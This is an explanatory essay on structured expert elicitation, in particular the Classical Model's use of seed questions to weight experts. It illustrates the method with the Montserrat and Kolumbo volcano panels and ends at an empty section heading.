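# Seed questions for experts on hazards with little precedent: eruptions, ice sheets and emerging infections, and what they suggest for AI

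## Seed questions and how they weight experts

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for collecting experts' judgements as probabilities or ranges and combining them. Public bodies use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as the spread of radioactive material after a reactor accident or the next phase of an eruption. A panel meets to answer target questions, whose true answers nobody knows. Some panels also answer seed questions, or calibration questions. The organisers know the true answers to these, or soon will, but the experts do not. Each expert's score on the seed questions determines how much weight their answers to the target questions receive.

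Seed questions can be very different from target questions. In 2018 a panel on ice sheets answered a seed question about the mass balance of Iceland's glaciers in 2009/2010 (the ice they gained over the year less the ice they lost) and a target question about Antarctica's contribution to sea level in 2300. Experts who did well on questions like the Icelandic one got more weight in the panel's estimate for Antarctica. Organisers of panels on volcanoes and new infections have also weighted experts by their answers to seed questions quite unlike the targets, and anyone who wants to score experts on advanced AI would have to consider doing the same.

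### From three numbers to a score

The best-known way to turn experts' seed answers into weights is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology and set out in full in 1991. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because the analyst treats each expert's probabilities as a statistical hypothesis and tests it against the true answers to the seed questions.

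The official account of the method is *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999), a manual for the European Commission that grew out of a joint European and American study of nuclear accidents. In it, Cooke and Goossens explain why they want to score experts. Where uncertainty is large, experts disagree, and a decision-maker who follows one of them can be accused of partiality. Giving every expert equal weight avoids that accusation, and Cooke and Goossens prefer it when nothing better is available. But the combined answer tends to grow vaguer as the panel grows, and a single expert with unusual views can shift it a long way. They propose that everyone with a stake in the result agree beforehand on a rule for combining the answers that includes an empirical check on the experts. They call the outcome "rational consensus", though the experts need not agree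 with one another.

For each seed or target question, an expert typically gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their uncertainty about the answer. An expert who answers 10, 20 and 50 thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below 10, a 50 percent chance of being below 20, and a 5 percent chance of being above 50. The span from 10 to 50 is the expert's 90 percent range.

The three numbers create four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th and the 50th, 45 percent between the 50th and the 95th, and 5 percent above the 95th. Write these expected shares as p, and the shares in which the true answers to the seeds actually fell as s. The discrepancy between them is

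I = Σ s ln(s/p),

summed over the four intervals. An interval that caught no true answers adds nothing to the sum. I is zero when the two sets of shares agree and grows as they diverge.

Some discrepancy will arise by chance, especially with few seeds. To allow for this, the analyst multiplies I by 2N, where N is the number of seeds. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, 2N·I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The analyst uses this distribution to find the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed. This p-value is the expert's statistical accuracy, or calibration score, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

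### Two experts and ten seeds

Suppose two experts answer the same ten seed questions, and the true answers fall across their intervals as follows.

| Position of the true answer | Expected, out of ten | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5th to 50th percentile | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 50th to 95th percentile | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
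| Discrepancy I | | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| 2N·I | | 0.89 | 15.01 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.0018 |

For A, the two outer intervals contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.1386 and the two inner ones 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.0942, so I = 0.0444. The same sum for B is 1.0751 − 0.3244 = 0.7507. Two of the ten true answers lay outside A's 90 percent ranges, where one would be expected, which is no cause for concern. Six lay outside B's, and if B's probabilities were right, a record that poor would turn up in about two of every thousand panels.

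A's 0.83 is also the highest score possible with ten seeds, because a perfect score would require half a true answer below the 5th percentile and half above the 95th. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that a perfect 1 takes at least twenty seeds. Excessive caution also lowers the score. An expert whose 90 percent ranges caught all ten true answers, five on each side of the median, would score 0.55. A consistent lean in one direction lowers the score far more. If all ten true answers fell between the 5th percentile and the median, the expert would score about 0.001, even though every answer was within range.

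With so few seeds, one or two answers can change a score greatly. If two of B's six misses, one at each end of the range, had fallen just inside it, B would have scored 0.10, more than fifty times B's actual score. Cooke and Goossens therefore tell analysts to repeat the calculation with each seed left out in turn. They report that even with twenty seeds, leaving one out can change an expert's score by a factor of two, although the combined distributions usually change much less.

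Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts whose answers to ten seeds differed only in four medians. One expert's four medians exactly equalled the true values. The formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it, so this expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane add that the chi-squared curve fits poorly at ten seeds, and they would treat any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. The weights still use the exact scores, so, other things being equal, the expert with 0.83 would have about twice the influence of the one with 0.39.

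### Information, weights and the cut-off

An expert could earn a respectable statistical accuracy with ranges too wide to help anyone, so the Classical Model includes a second measure. The information score measures how narrow an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles (and the true answer, if the question is a seed) and usually extends it by 10 percent at each end. When the answers span several orders of magnitude, the analyst works on a logarithmic scale. If r stands for the shares of this whole interval that an expert's four intervals occupy, the information score for the question is

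Σ p ln(p/r),

with p again equal to 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. The expert's overall information score is the average across questions.

In Hanea and Nane's examples, which use a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15 despite their width, because the expert has put 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17. This score barely depends on the true answers, so the analyst can calculate it for target questions as well as seeds. Statistical accuracy can be calculated only for seeds, so on the target questions, which matter most, the method can directly measure only how confident each expert is.

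An expert's weight is the product of their statistical accuracy and information scores, divided by the total of these products across the panel. Accuracy dominates because, according to Cooke and Goossens, it varies between experts by a factor of ten thousand in a typical panel, while information seldom varies by more than a factor of three. If A and B have equal information scores, A receives 99.8 percent of the weight and B 0.2 percent. If B's information score were three times A's, A would still receive more than 99 percent.

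The combined answer to a target question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Suppose the target is a percentage, for which A answers 40, 50 and 60 and B answers 5, 15 and 25. Equal weighting gives a combined 90 percent range of about 6 to 59, with a median near 35, which is outside both experts' ranges. Performance weighting gives a range of about 38 to 60, with a median of 50. B's answers barely affect this second result because the weights depend entirely on how the experts scored on ten seed questions about other matters.

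Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off also receive no weight. The cut-off is meant to keep experts honest. Cooke and Goossens illustrate how scoring can encourage dishonesty with a naive rule that scores experts by the probability they gave to whatever outcome occurred. Under that rule, an expert who thinks one outcome somewhat likelier than the rest does best by claiming to be certain of it. Under a "strictly proper" rule, experts maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. Cooke proved that the product of accuracy and information has this property in the long run, provided that there is some cut-off above zero, but the proof does not determine where the cut-off should lie.

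Analysts usually choose the cut-off by trial. They try each possible cut-off, form the combination that results, and score that combination on the seeds as though it were one more expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the highest product of accuracy and information. This can leave a single expert with all the weight, as happened in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 would also exclude many experts. Hanea and Nane found that 73 percent of 322 experts from studies before 2006 had scored below that level.

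The people who commission a study sometimes resist such results. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes a British panel on erosion inside dams in which at least six of the eleven experts had to keep some weight. Most of the estimates were close to those from the unconstrained calculation, but the answers to a few questions changed notably. Aspinall was not surprised, since the experts at issue had low scores and little influence to begin with.

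### Choosing the questions

The weights depend on which questions the organisers pick, and Cooke and Goossens admit they have no sure procedure for picking them. Their guidance classifies questions by field and by whether the answer exists yet. Domain questions fall within the expert's own field, while adjacent questions come from a neighbouring field in which the expert should still be able to make an educated guess. A prediction concerns a value that does not yet exist when the expert answers, and a retrodiction concerns one that exists but is unknown to the expert, as with the Icelandic glaciers.

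Cooke and Goossens rate domain predictions highest because these are closest to the target questions, but note that they are also the hardest to find. They rate adjacent retrodictions lowest. Hanea and Nane keep this ranking and call adjacent retrodictions a "last resort". They report that most panels use domain retrodictions or adjacent predictions, which rank in the middle.

Cooke and Goossens rule out seed questions on general knowledge, such as the population of Wrocław. They cite an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers did significantly better than students on technical questions, in both accuracy and information, but no better on general knowledge. Skill at stating one's uncertainty seems to depend at least partly on knowing the subject, so questions outside the subject would not measure that skill.

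The guide also recommends at least ten seeds for each sub-field, drawn from several experiments so that one odd result does not affect them all. Specialists in a small field tend to know what their colleagues are measuring, so the organisers should not reveal where the data come from. If possible, the analyst who conducts the interviews should not know the answers.

Two decades later, Hanea and Nane recommend more seeds, at least 15 where a panel has up to 35 target questions and a day or more to work in, though they say this number comes from experience rather than proper studies. They want seeds in exactly the same format as the targets, since they see no reason to believe that good performance on one type of task carries over to another. They also warn against seeds that test memory, and say a seed should make the expert weigh several sources of uncertainty together, as the target questions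 will.

When a quantity can't practically be measured, organisers can often ask about the same quantity at a smaller scale. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, give the example of a toxic release, where the plume's width can be measured 1 km downwind but not, in practice, at 50 km. In a Dutch study of flood defences, the seed questions concerned the ratio of predicted to measured water levels at about 2 metres above the baseline, and the target questions concerned the same ratio above 3.5 metres. In a study of space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked debris particles that entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, and the targets concerned the flow of debris over the following ten years. The subject matched, but the experts had no year-by-year knowledge. They assumed steady growth, but the real numbers fluctuated, and Cooke and Goossens count the choice of seeds as a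 failure.

### What the method assumes

A seed score is useful only if it indicates how good an expert's answers are on the questions nobody can score. The Classical Model rests on the assumption that experts' past performance, as measured on the seeds, is a guide to their future performance. Aspinall calls this assumption "fundamental" and adds that Bayesian methods of combining experts rest on it too. Seed relevance is the degree to which the assumption holds for a particular set of questions. Cooke and Goossens wrote in 1999 that there was "no direct proof" of it for adjacent retrodictions, the weakest class. Researchers have since gathered evidence on both sides.

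In their later review, Cooke and Goossens ask the sponsor of a study whether an expert who was confident and badly wrong on the seed questions should have the same influence on the target questions as one who was precise and statistically accurate. Equal weighting is also a judgment, because it treats the difference between the two records as irrelevant to the targets. The choice is easy when the seeds are measurements of the same plume at a shorter distance. It becomes harder when the seeds resemble the targets less, and for an event with no precedent the resemblance is bound to be weak.

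Cooke and Goossens argue that usable seeds must exist even so. A question suits an expert panel only if there are relevant theories and measurements but no practical way to measure the quantity itself. This rules out the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and the proclivities of a god, on which there are no experts. The relevant measurements can supply the seeds. The argument is most persuasive in an example from Hanea and Nane, where a panel had to judge the effects of the parasite *Bonamia ostreae* on the oyster *Ostrea chilensis*. The pairing was so new that there were no data on it, so the organisers took their seeds from the same parasite in another oyster and from a related parasite in the same oyster.

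The argument establishes that something measurable will lie near the target, but not that experts who are accurate about the first will be accurate about the second. The oyster panel had closely related measurements on each side of the gap. The collapse of an ice sheet may have none. The available measurements describe ice that is melting, thickening or sliding at ordinary rates, and the answer for 2300 may depend on processes that have left little or no trace in them. An expert can know these measurements thoroughly, score well on questions about them, and have no particular insight into how the ordinary behaviour might break down.

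In one study, Dutch weather forecasters issued probabilities for rain, visibility and wind over six years. Their probabilities for the first 12 hours were much better calibrated than those for later periods, although the forecasters and the quantities were the same. Cooke and Goossens attribute the difference to the forecasters' scientific models, which work better for the near future, and take it as a sign that real expertise contributes to good calibration. If they are right, a good score on questions the models handle well is least reliable as a guide to performance where the models are weakest, as they usually are for events without precedent.

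The organisers of such a panel also cannot expect to find out afterwards, because no one on the 2018 panel will be alive to see the sea level in 2300. In a study of property investment, by contrast, the seeds were office rents in Dutch cities and the targets were rents on the firm's own buildings, and the analysts could compare the answers to both with actual rents within a year.

Cooke and Goossens write in their review that if the analyst can find no relevant seeds, rational consensus is not a feasible goal. The analyst should then settle for a survey of opinion across the expert community, or for a panel that balances the interested parties and weights them equally.

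## Montserrat: seed questions written in the first weeks of an eruption

In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano, on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, began erupting after about 400 years of quiet. Within weeks, organisers had written a handful of seed questions for the scientists monitoring it, and they scored newcomers to the team on the same questions for years afterwards. This was the first use of a formal elicitation procedure in a volcanic emergency. No one alive had seen this volcano erupt before, and the organisers had very little time to find seed questions that resembled the ones they needed answered.

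### The quarrel on Guadeloupe

The plan for a formal procedure predated the eruption and grew out of a crisis in 1976 on the French island of Guadeloupe, where the volcano La Soufrière produced a swarm of earthquakes and steam explosions. Sparks and Aspinall recount in *Volcanic Activity* how scientists disagreed in public about what would follow. One group, led by Haroun Tazieff, judged that no major eruption was coming. Others thought one was possible and would endanger more than 70,000 people. The authorities remembered that Montagne Pelée had killed as many as 29,000 people on Martinique in 1902, and they ordered an evacuation. It lasted three months and cost several hundred million dollars, but magma never reached the surface.

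Aspinall describes bitter recrimination among the scientists afterwards and a debilitating loss of credibility for volcanology. Sparks and Aspinall think the more cautious scientists better understood how little anyone knew about the volcano, although events seemed to vindicate Tazieff. The outcome could not settle who was right, because a 30 percent chance of catastrophe may well justify an evacuation, even though catastrophe usually won't follow. Judging whose probabilities deserve trust requires comparing many of them with what happened, and Guadeloupe was only one event.

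In 1994 Aspinall and Gordon Woo, a specialist in the mathematics of natural disasters, proposed that volcanologists use the Classical Model in future crises. Scientists answer separately under this procedure. Aspinall argues that this protects people who hesitate to give their real opinion on a life-or-death matter in front of colleagues, let alone politicians and reporters. It also limits the influence of what he calls "self-promoting, opinionated, publicity-hungry" experts, whose advice had misled authorities in other eruptions.

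### Seeds drawn up in haste

The eruption on Montserrat tested the proposal almost at once. The volcano takes up about a third of the small island, which then had some 12,000 inhabitants. The scientists came from different specialisms, joined and left the team over the months, and disagreed widely about what the volcano would do.

The first elicitations took place in August and September 1995. The target questions followed an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible next step with a probability. The experts judged whether, in the following six months, magma would reach the surface, whether it would first appear as an explosion or as a lava dome (a mound of stiff lava over the vent), and where any pyroclastic flows would go. Pyroclastic flows are avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. The team returned to the tree as the eruption developed.

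The organisers wrote a small set of seed questions "in some urgency", as Aspinall puts it. One of his two examples asked for the percentage of deaths caused by pyroclastic flows worldwide. The other asked for the approximate published cost of a well-known evacuation, which he does not name. The experts gave a value and an uncertainty range for each.

The set seems to have had only five questions. Cooke and Goossens's review of past panels lists two Montserrat panels, one with 11 experts and eight seed questions and the other with 77 experts and five. The larger one is labelled as the volcano observatory's seeds, and its size matches Aspinall's report that he scored more than seventy people. These were nearly all the scientists and technical support staff who had worked at the observatory in the eruption's first ten years.

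With only five seed questions, an expert's score depends a great deal on luck. The highest possible statistical accuracy with five is 0.74. The best of the 77 experts scored 0.61. The formula gives that score when one true answer lies outside the expert's 90 percent range and the other four lie inside it, two on each side of the median. A second miss at the same end would have reduced the score to 0.10. An expert who missed all five, four at one end and one at the other, would have scored about 0.000016.

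### Reasoning or scholarship

Aspinall defends the questions by saying they were meant to test how people reason about volcanic hazards, not their scientific knowledge or scholarship. Few experts would have known the exact global share of deaths from pyroclastic flows, but on this view they did not need to. They needed to work towards a sensible figure from scattered facts and give a range that reflected how uncertain the result was.

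There was also a practical reason to test judgement. The team included local technicians, many of whom had more direct experience of the eruption than some of the visiting scientists. Aspinall says that a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored the technicians' views. They might also have received low weights if tested on academic volcanology, but they had a chance to earn high ones when tested on judgement.

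Research on probability judgement gives the argument some support. In *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017) cite earlier psychological work in which tests of knowledge did not correlate with calibration. In their own 2011 survey, they asked scientists at volcano observatories how likely a major eruption of their volcano was within 3, 30 and 300 years. They asked for the answer in several forms, including a verbal scale, a "1 chance in" figure and the number of years within which an eruption was certain. Of 70 respondents, 71 percent gave answers that were inconsistent in some way. Working on a volcano every day does not guarantee skill with probabilities, so there is reason to test that skill separately.

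It is less clear that the Montserrat questions tested the skill the forecasts required. Experts had to forecast collapses of the lava dome, the main source of pyroclastic flows on the island. According to Sparks and Aspinall, the dome grew in pulses, each of which pushed out a lobe of lava in a particular direction. Rockfalls and flows tended to start at the front of the lobe and travel the same way, so the threat to a valley rose sharply when a lobe pointed towards it. Shallow earthquakes or a change in the rhythm of ground tilt could mark the start of a new pulse. Most collapses big enough to threaten populated areas came within hours or days of one, and from May to December 1997 they came fairly regularly, every six or seven weeks.

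A forecaster therefore had to read the earthquake and tilt records, notice which way the lava was moving, and judge how long a pattern would last. Estimating worldwide deaths instead requires knowing that a few disasters account for many of them, and weighing the deaths in those disasters against deaths from other causes, such as mudflows. Estimating the cost of an evacuation has even less to do with forecasting an eruption, since it is a question about economics. An expert could answer both questions well and still misread the tilt records, and a technician skilled at reading them might never have thought about deaths worldwide or evacuation costs.

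The seed questions could still show how experts behave when they know little. A technician with no idea what an evacuation costs could give a very wide range that included the true figure and lose little weight, while a confident professor whose narrow range missed it would lose a lot. Five questions might be enough to expose the worst of those who habitually overstate what they know, who are dangerous advisers on a volcano that no one has seen erupt.

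This defence holds only if overconfidence carries over from one subject to another. The experiment with technical teachers gives reason to doubt this, because their advantage over students disappeared on general knowledge. Questions about volcanic disasters are closer to the targets than general knowledge is, but they are still at best adjacent retrodictions, the weakest class of seed. Aspinall's own chapter describes seeds in general as "closely resembling the variables of interest", but the two examples from Montserrat do not fit that description.

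The targets also differed in form from the seeds. Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, gives a typical one, which asked for the probability that the first significant development within the next year would be a return of lava to the surface. The panel answered 34 percent, with a range from 6 to 66 percent. Lava either returns or does not, so the outcome cannot be checked against that range in the way the true answer to a seed can.

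In the first weeks the organisers could hardly have written much better questions about this volcano's own behaviour, because it had shown so little. They might have asked about dome-building volcanoes elsewhere, such as Mount St Helens in the United States, which grew a dome in the early 1980s in episodes regular enough for scientists to forecast. Within two years Montserrat had produced long records of tilt, earthquakes and collapses, and an organiser could have asked experts to predict the next month's readings. Those questions would have been domain predictions, the strongest class of seed.

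The organisers kept the original set anyway, and Aspinall was still reporting scores on it in 2006. Using the same questions let an analyst compare a newcomer with someone who had joined in 1995. In *Risk assessment case history*, Aspinall and Wadge (2015) also argue for keeping the same method of calculating risk during a long crisis, because a change can shift the estimated risk and so cause doubt among officials and confusion among the public. But new seeds would not have required a new method, and reusing five questions for a decade made it more likely that someone would hear the answers before taking the test.

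### Reducing the power of the test

With the calibration test at full strength, the highest weight in the group of more than seventy was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall then lowered what he calls the power of the test, which means calculating statistical accuracy as usual but with a smaller, "effective" number of seeds. At a power of 0.5, ten seeds count as five. The discrepancy between an expert's probabilities and the true answers stays the same, but with fewer effective seeds it is easier to attribute to chance.

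The table gives Aspinall's ratios for Montserrat. It also shows the same adjustment applied to A and B, the imaginary experts in the ten-seed example above, assuming their information scores are equal.

| Power | Highest to lowest weight, Montserrat | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Weight of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48,000:1 | 0.83 | 0.0018 | 460:1 |
| 0.5 | 174:1 | 0.93 | 0.057 | 16:1 |
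| 0.33 | 27:1 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 5.5:1 |

B's share of the weight rises from 0.2 percent to about 15 percent, even though neither A nor B has changed an answer. If the Montserrat set had five seed questions, a power of 0.33 would make them count as fewer than two.

Aspinall says that the people who commission a study often doubt whether scores on the seeds are a valid basis for weights, as they did on Montserrat. He writes that weights with a narrower spread are "more tolerable to the stakeholders". When Cooke and Goossens chose the cut-off by the usual trial method, a single expert received all the weight in both Montserrat panels. A government would struggle to explain that it had moved families out of their homes on the judgement of one person in 77, selected by five questions about other matters. Aspinall switched this optimisation off when he calculated the ratios in the table, so everyone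 kept some weight. In *Performance-based expert judgement*, Aspinall (2005) told a workshop on nuclear safety that the volcano work had typically used a low power to limit the range of weights.

Lower power makes the combined distributions wider and less informative. Aspinall reports that their statistical accuracy on the seeds hardly changed. He also sees an advantage in the extra width, because it gives a cautious picture of how far the experts really disagreed.

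The Classical Model allows for reduced power because, as seed questions accumulate, every expert who is less than perfectly calibrated drifts towards the lowest score the software can compute, and the scores stop distinguishing between them. The five seeds on Montserrat were too few to cause this problem, and the adjustment there mainly made the weights acceptable.

There is also a statistical case for lowering the power, though Aspinall does not make it in these terms. Five answers about deaths and costs are weak evidence of how well someone will forecast a dome collapse, and they cannot justify trusting one colleague 48,000 times as much as another. A lower power produces weights closer to what the evidence can support. But to choose the right power, an analyst would need to know how relevant the seed questions were, and nobody had measured that. The choice between ratios of 174:1, 27:1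 and 1:1 therefore remained a matter of judgement.

Aspinall lists this among the drawbacks of the method. He concedes that scores for individual experts are "perhaps, more difficult to justify" in volcanology than in more precisely defined fields such as meteorology. A weather forecaster issues probabilities every day and soon learns what happened. Donovan and colleagues similarly point out that volcanologists are mostly asked about single events, such as an explosion of a particular volcano in the next six months, for which there are no frequencies to check against. Aspinall answers that analysts can ease such reservations by constraining the weights until the stakeholders accept them. Doing so does not make the seed questions more relevant.

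Aspinall's 2013 lecture, given after 16 years of elicitations on Montserrat, lists among the open issues whether the facilitator, the client or both should select the seed questions, and whether analysts should use optimised weights, equal weights or weights that retain a quorum of experts. Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo (2012), in *The use of belief-based probabilistic methods in volcanology*, combined a global survey with detailed research on Montserrat and found that many volcanologists were open to these methods but that some concerns remained.

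### The forecasting record

The expert panels on Montserrat made a long series of forecasts whose outcomes are now known, which few panels on rare hazards have done. From 1997 a panel appointed by the British government assessed the risk, and in 2003 a Scientific Advisory Committee replaced it. The committee usually met every six months. At each meeting the experts typically judged 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large dome collapse or a sideways blast, most of them for the year ahead. Analysts weighted the judgements with the Classical Model and fed the results into simulations of how many people might die.

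Aspinall and Wadge, whose chapter draws on a longer review they published in 2014, tested 110 of these probabilities against what happened. They used the Brier Skill Score, which weather forecasters also use. The score begins with the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It then compares this error with that of a baseline forecast:

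Skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. Zero means the forecast did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse.

Aspinall's 2013 lecture gives the full count. Of the 110 forecasts, 84 (76 percent) had positive skill and 26 had zero or negative skill. Of the 75 forecasts about threats to life, 61 (81 percent) had positive skill, though Aspinall and Wadge give the share as 83 percent. The other 35 forecasts did less well, with 23 (66 percent) positive. Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had yet surprised the scientists or exceeded the size and intensity they had allowed for.

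How impressive this is depends on the baseline, which Aspinall and Wadge describe only as "uninformed". Suppose that lava did not return after a forecast that gave it a 34 percent chance of doing so. The squared error is 0.116. If the baseline is an even chance, its error is 0.25 and the forecast has a skill of 0.53. If past experience instead suggests a frequency of 10 percent, the baseline error in Aspinall's formula is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the same forecast has a skill of −0.29. A weather service can take its baseline from decades of records, but there was no obvious equivalent for a volcano that had been quiet for centuries.

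Counting positive scores can also make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. If the baseline is an even chance, anyone who gives every disaster a low probability will score positively each time one doesn't occur. A score barely above zero also counts as much as a high one. The committee met about twice a year and usually looked a year ahead, so many of its forecasts must have covered overlapping periods, and the 110 forecasts amount to fewer than 110 independent tests.

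Even with these reservations, the record suggests that the panel's probabilities carried real information about the volcano, and it is much better evidence than the seeds provide. The absence of deaths from the volcano since June 1997, when a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people, is weaker evidence about the forecasts, because the observatory advised on daily safety, and Aspinall and Wadge acknowledge that few if any official decisions can be traced directly to the committee's advice.

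However, the record does not test the seed questions, because all 110 probabilities came from the combined panel. A combined forecast can beat a weak baseline even if its weights are useless or mildly harmful. The experts shared the same monitoring data and discussed the volcano together, so an equally weighted panel might have done just as well. The low power setting makes this harder to judge, because it brought the weighted answers closer to the equally weighted ones.

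Cooke and Goossens compare performance weighting with equal weighting, but on the same seed questions that determined the performance weights. In the 77-expert panel, performance weighting had a statistical accuracy of 0.61 and equal weighting 0.39. In the 11-expert panel, the scores were 0.66 and 0.53. All four scores are respectable, and most of the advantage of performance weighting came from narrower distributions, with information scores more than twice as high in both panels. The performance-weighting figures also come from the fully optimised weights.

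The direct test would be to recalculate the 110 forecasts with equal weights and compare the errors with those of the original forecasts. Analysts could also check whether people who scored well on the five seeds later made better individual forecasts. Aspinall and Wadge report neither comparison, although the Montserrat data were unusually well suited to both, with seed scores for more than seventy people and a long list of outcomes.

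Success in forecasting the volcano's familiar behaviour may not extend to unfamiliar behaviour, as a later elicitation shows. In October 2013, more than three years into a pause in the eruption, Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues asked ten experts about the volcano's condition (*Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations*, 2017). From the weighted answers, they calculated a 32 percent chance that it would next erupt within a year, 35 percent in one to five years, 20 percent in five to thirty years and 13 percent after that. The first year passed without an eruption, and the volcano was still quiet in September 2016.

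When Sheldrake and colleagues told the experts to assume that the volcano was still in the stop-start pattern it had followed since 1995, their forecasts on the underlying questions were broadly similar. When told to assume that it had entered a long dormancy, like the centuries before 1995, the experts gave forecasts that had little in common. Asked how likely the observed pause and gas emissions would be in that case, all but one gave a wide range centred on 50 percent. The same ten experts, with the same weights, answered in both cases. They had watched the stop-start pattern for 18 years, but nobody had monitored the volcano during a long dormancy, and they had almost no shared understanding of how it would behave in one.

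## Later volcano panels: Kolumbo, La Réunion and New Zealand

The organisers on Montserrat had a few weeks to write seed questions while the volcano was already erupting. Organisers of later panels have worked on quiet volcanoes or imaginary eruptions, with more time to prepare and three or four times as many seeds. Their seeds were much closer to the target questions in subject, but many still differed greatly from them in form and in the reasoning they required.

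### Kolumbo's twenty seeds

Kolumbo is an underwater volcano in the Aegean Sea, a few kilometres from the Greek island of Santorini. It last erupted in 1650. A cone of pumice broke the surface after about twelve days, and the eruption reached an explosive climax on 29 September. Cerminara, Baxter and colleagues report in *Gas transport dynamics at Kolumbo submarine volcano* that a cloud of volcanic gas killed 50 people and thousands of animals on Santorini. The island may now hold more than 80,000 people in the tourist season, according to *Future eruptions of the Kolumbo volcanic field* (2025). No instruments recorded the 1650 eruption, so anyone assessing the next one has to rely on old accounts, seabed deposits and evidence from other volcanoes.

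In *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece*, Bevilacqua, de' Michieli Vitturi and colleagues (2025) used the Classical Model to combine 15 specialists' judgements on 64 target questions. The specialists met on Santorini in May 2023 and in Pisa that October. They had to reconstruct the 1650 eruption and then judge where the next vent would open, what kind of magma it would erupt, how large a tsunami might follow, and how likely an eruption was within 30 years.

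*Questionnaires adopted in the Kolumbo elicitation*, a file that accompanies the paper, contains all 20 seeds. The table sorts them by their connection to Kolumbo, a grouping the organisers did not use.

| Connection | Seeds | Examples | Nearest targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolumbo or Santorini | 4 | Earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more within 30 km of Kolumbo, 1910–2010; scatter in the chemistry of Kolumbo's pumice | Composition of the next magma; chance of an eruption within 30 years |
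| Other volcanoes | 11 (one later dropped) | Drop of the caldera block at Pinatubo in 1991; height of the 2022 Hunga Tonga tsunami on an island 75 km away | Size of the 1650 eruption; height of a tsunami on Santorini |
| Worldwide catalogues | 3 | Share of volcanic tsunamis that submarine eruptions caused directly | Chance of a major tsunami |
| Ash-dispersal models | 2 | Width of a modelled volcanic cloud 130 km downwind | Distance a gas cloud would travel |

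Only one of the 17 seeds in the May set, the earthquake count, concerned Kolumbo itself. The organisers added the other three local questions in October.

Some of the questions about other volcanoes suit the targets well. One asked how steep the cone of Myojinsho, a shallow submarine volcano in Japan, was in 1993. The steepness of such cones matters because the Kolumbo experts thought that a collapsing pumice cone might have caused the tsunami of 1650. Another question was about Kick'em Jenny, a submarine volcano in the Caribbean. Instruments had detected underwater sound waves from it in 14 separate episodes, and the experts estimated how many of these also produced visible signs of an eruption. This is relevant because an eruption at Kolumbo could also begin on the seabed without anyone noticing.

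Other seeds have little to do with any target. Two came from a study of caldera collapse, which no target covered. One was how long magma drained from beneath Katmai, in Alaska, before the ground gave way in 1912, and the other was how far the block sank at Pinatubo, in the Philippines. Another seed was how far to one side of the crater at Mount Unzen, in Japan, a mathematical model had placed the source of magma pressure. An expert could be badly wrong about that distance and still have a sound view of Kolumbo.

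The two questions on ash-dispersal models are the most interesting as tests of reasoning, because the organisers supplied most of the numbers. In one, a model predicted that fairly coarse ash would leave 110 kg per square metre at 10 km from the vent and 1.2 kg at 50 km. For finer ash it predicted 2.4 kg at 50 km, and the experts had to estimate its prediction for 10 km. Fine ash stays in the air longer, so if more of it lands far away, less should land nearby. The answer is therefore probably below 110 kg, although simple proportion gives 220 kg. Nobody is likely to remember the figure, and an expert who understands how ash falls has a real advantage. But the correct answer is the model's output, so an expert who thought the model unrealistic would have had to set that opinion aside to score well.

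### Amounts and probabilities

Of the 64 target questions, 34 were about the probability of an event, such as a vent opening in the main crater or a wave of at least 5 metres reaching Santorini. No seed question was about the probability of an event, and the four with answers in percent were about shares or ratios that somebody had already calculated from data.

As on Montserrat, the experts gave a range for each probability, and no later eruption could show whether the range was right. For more than half of the Kolumbo questions, it was therefore impossible to follow Hanea and Nane's advice that seed and target questions should have the same format.

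It was easier to follow for the 12 targets about quantities in the 1650 eruption, such as the volume of magma and the duration of the climax. These resemble the seed questions about past eruptions elsewhere, although the evidence about 1650 is poorer. If the seed scores indicate how well the experts judged any of the Kolumbo targets, they should do so for these 12.

### One seed dropped and three added

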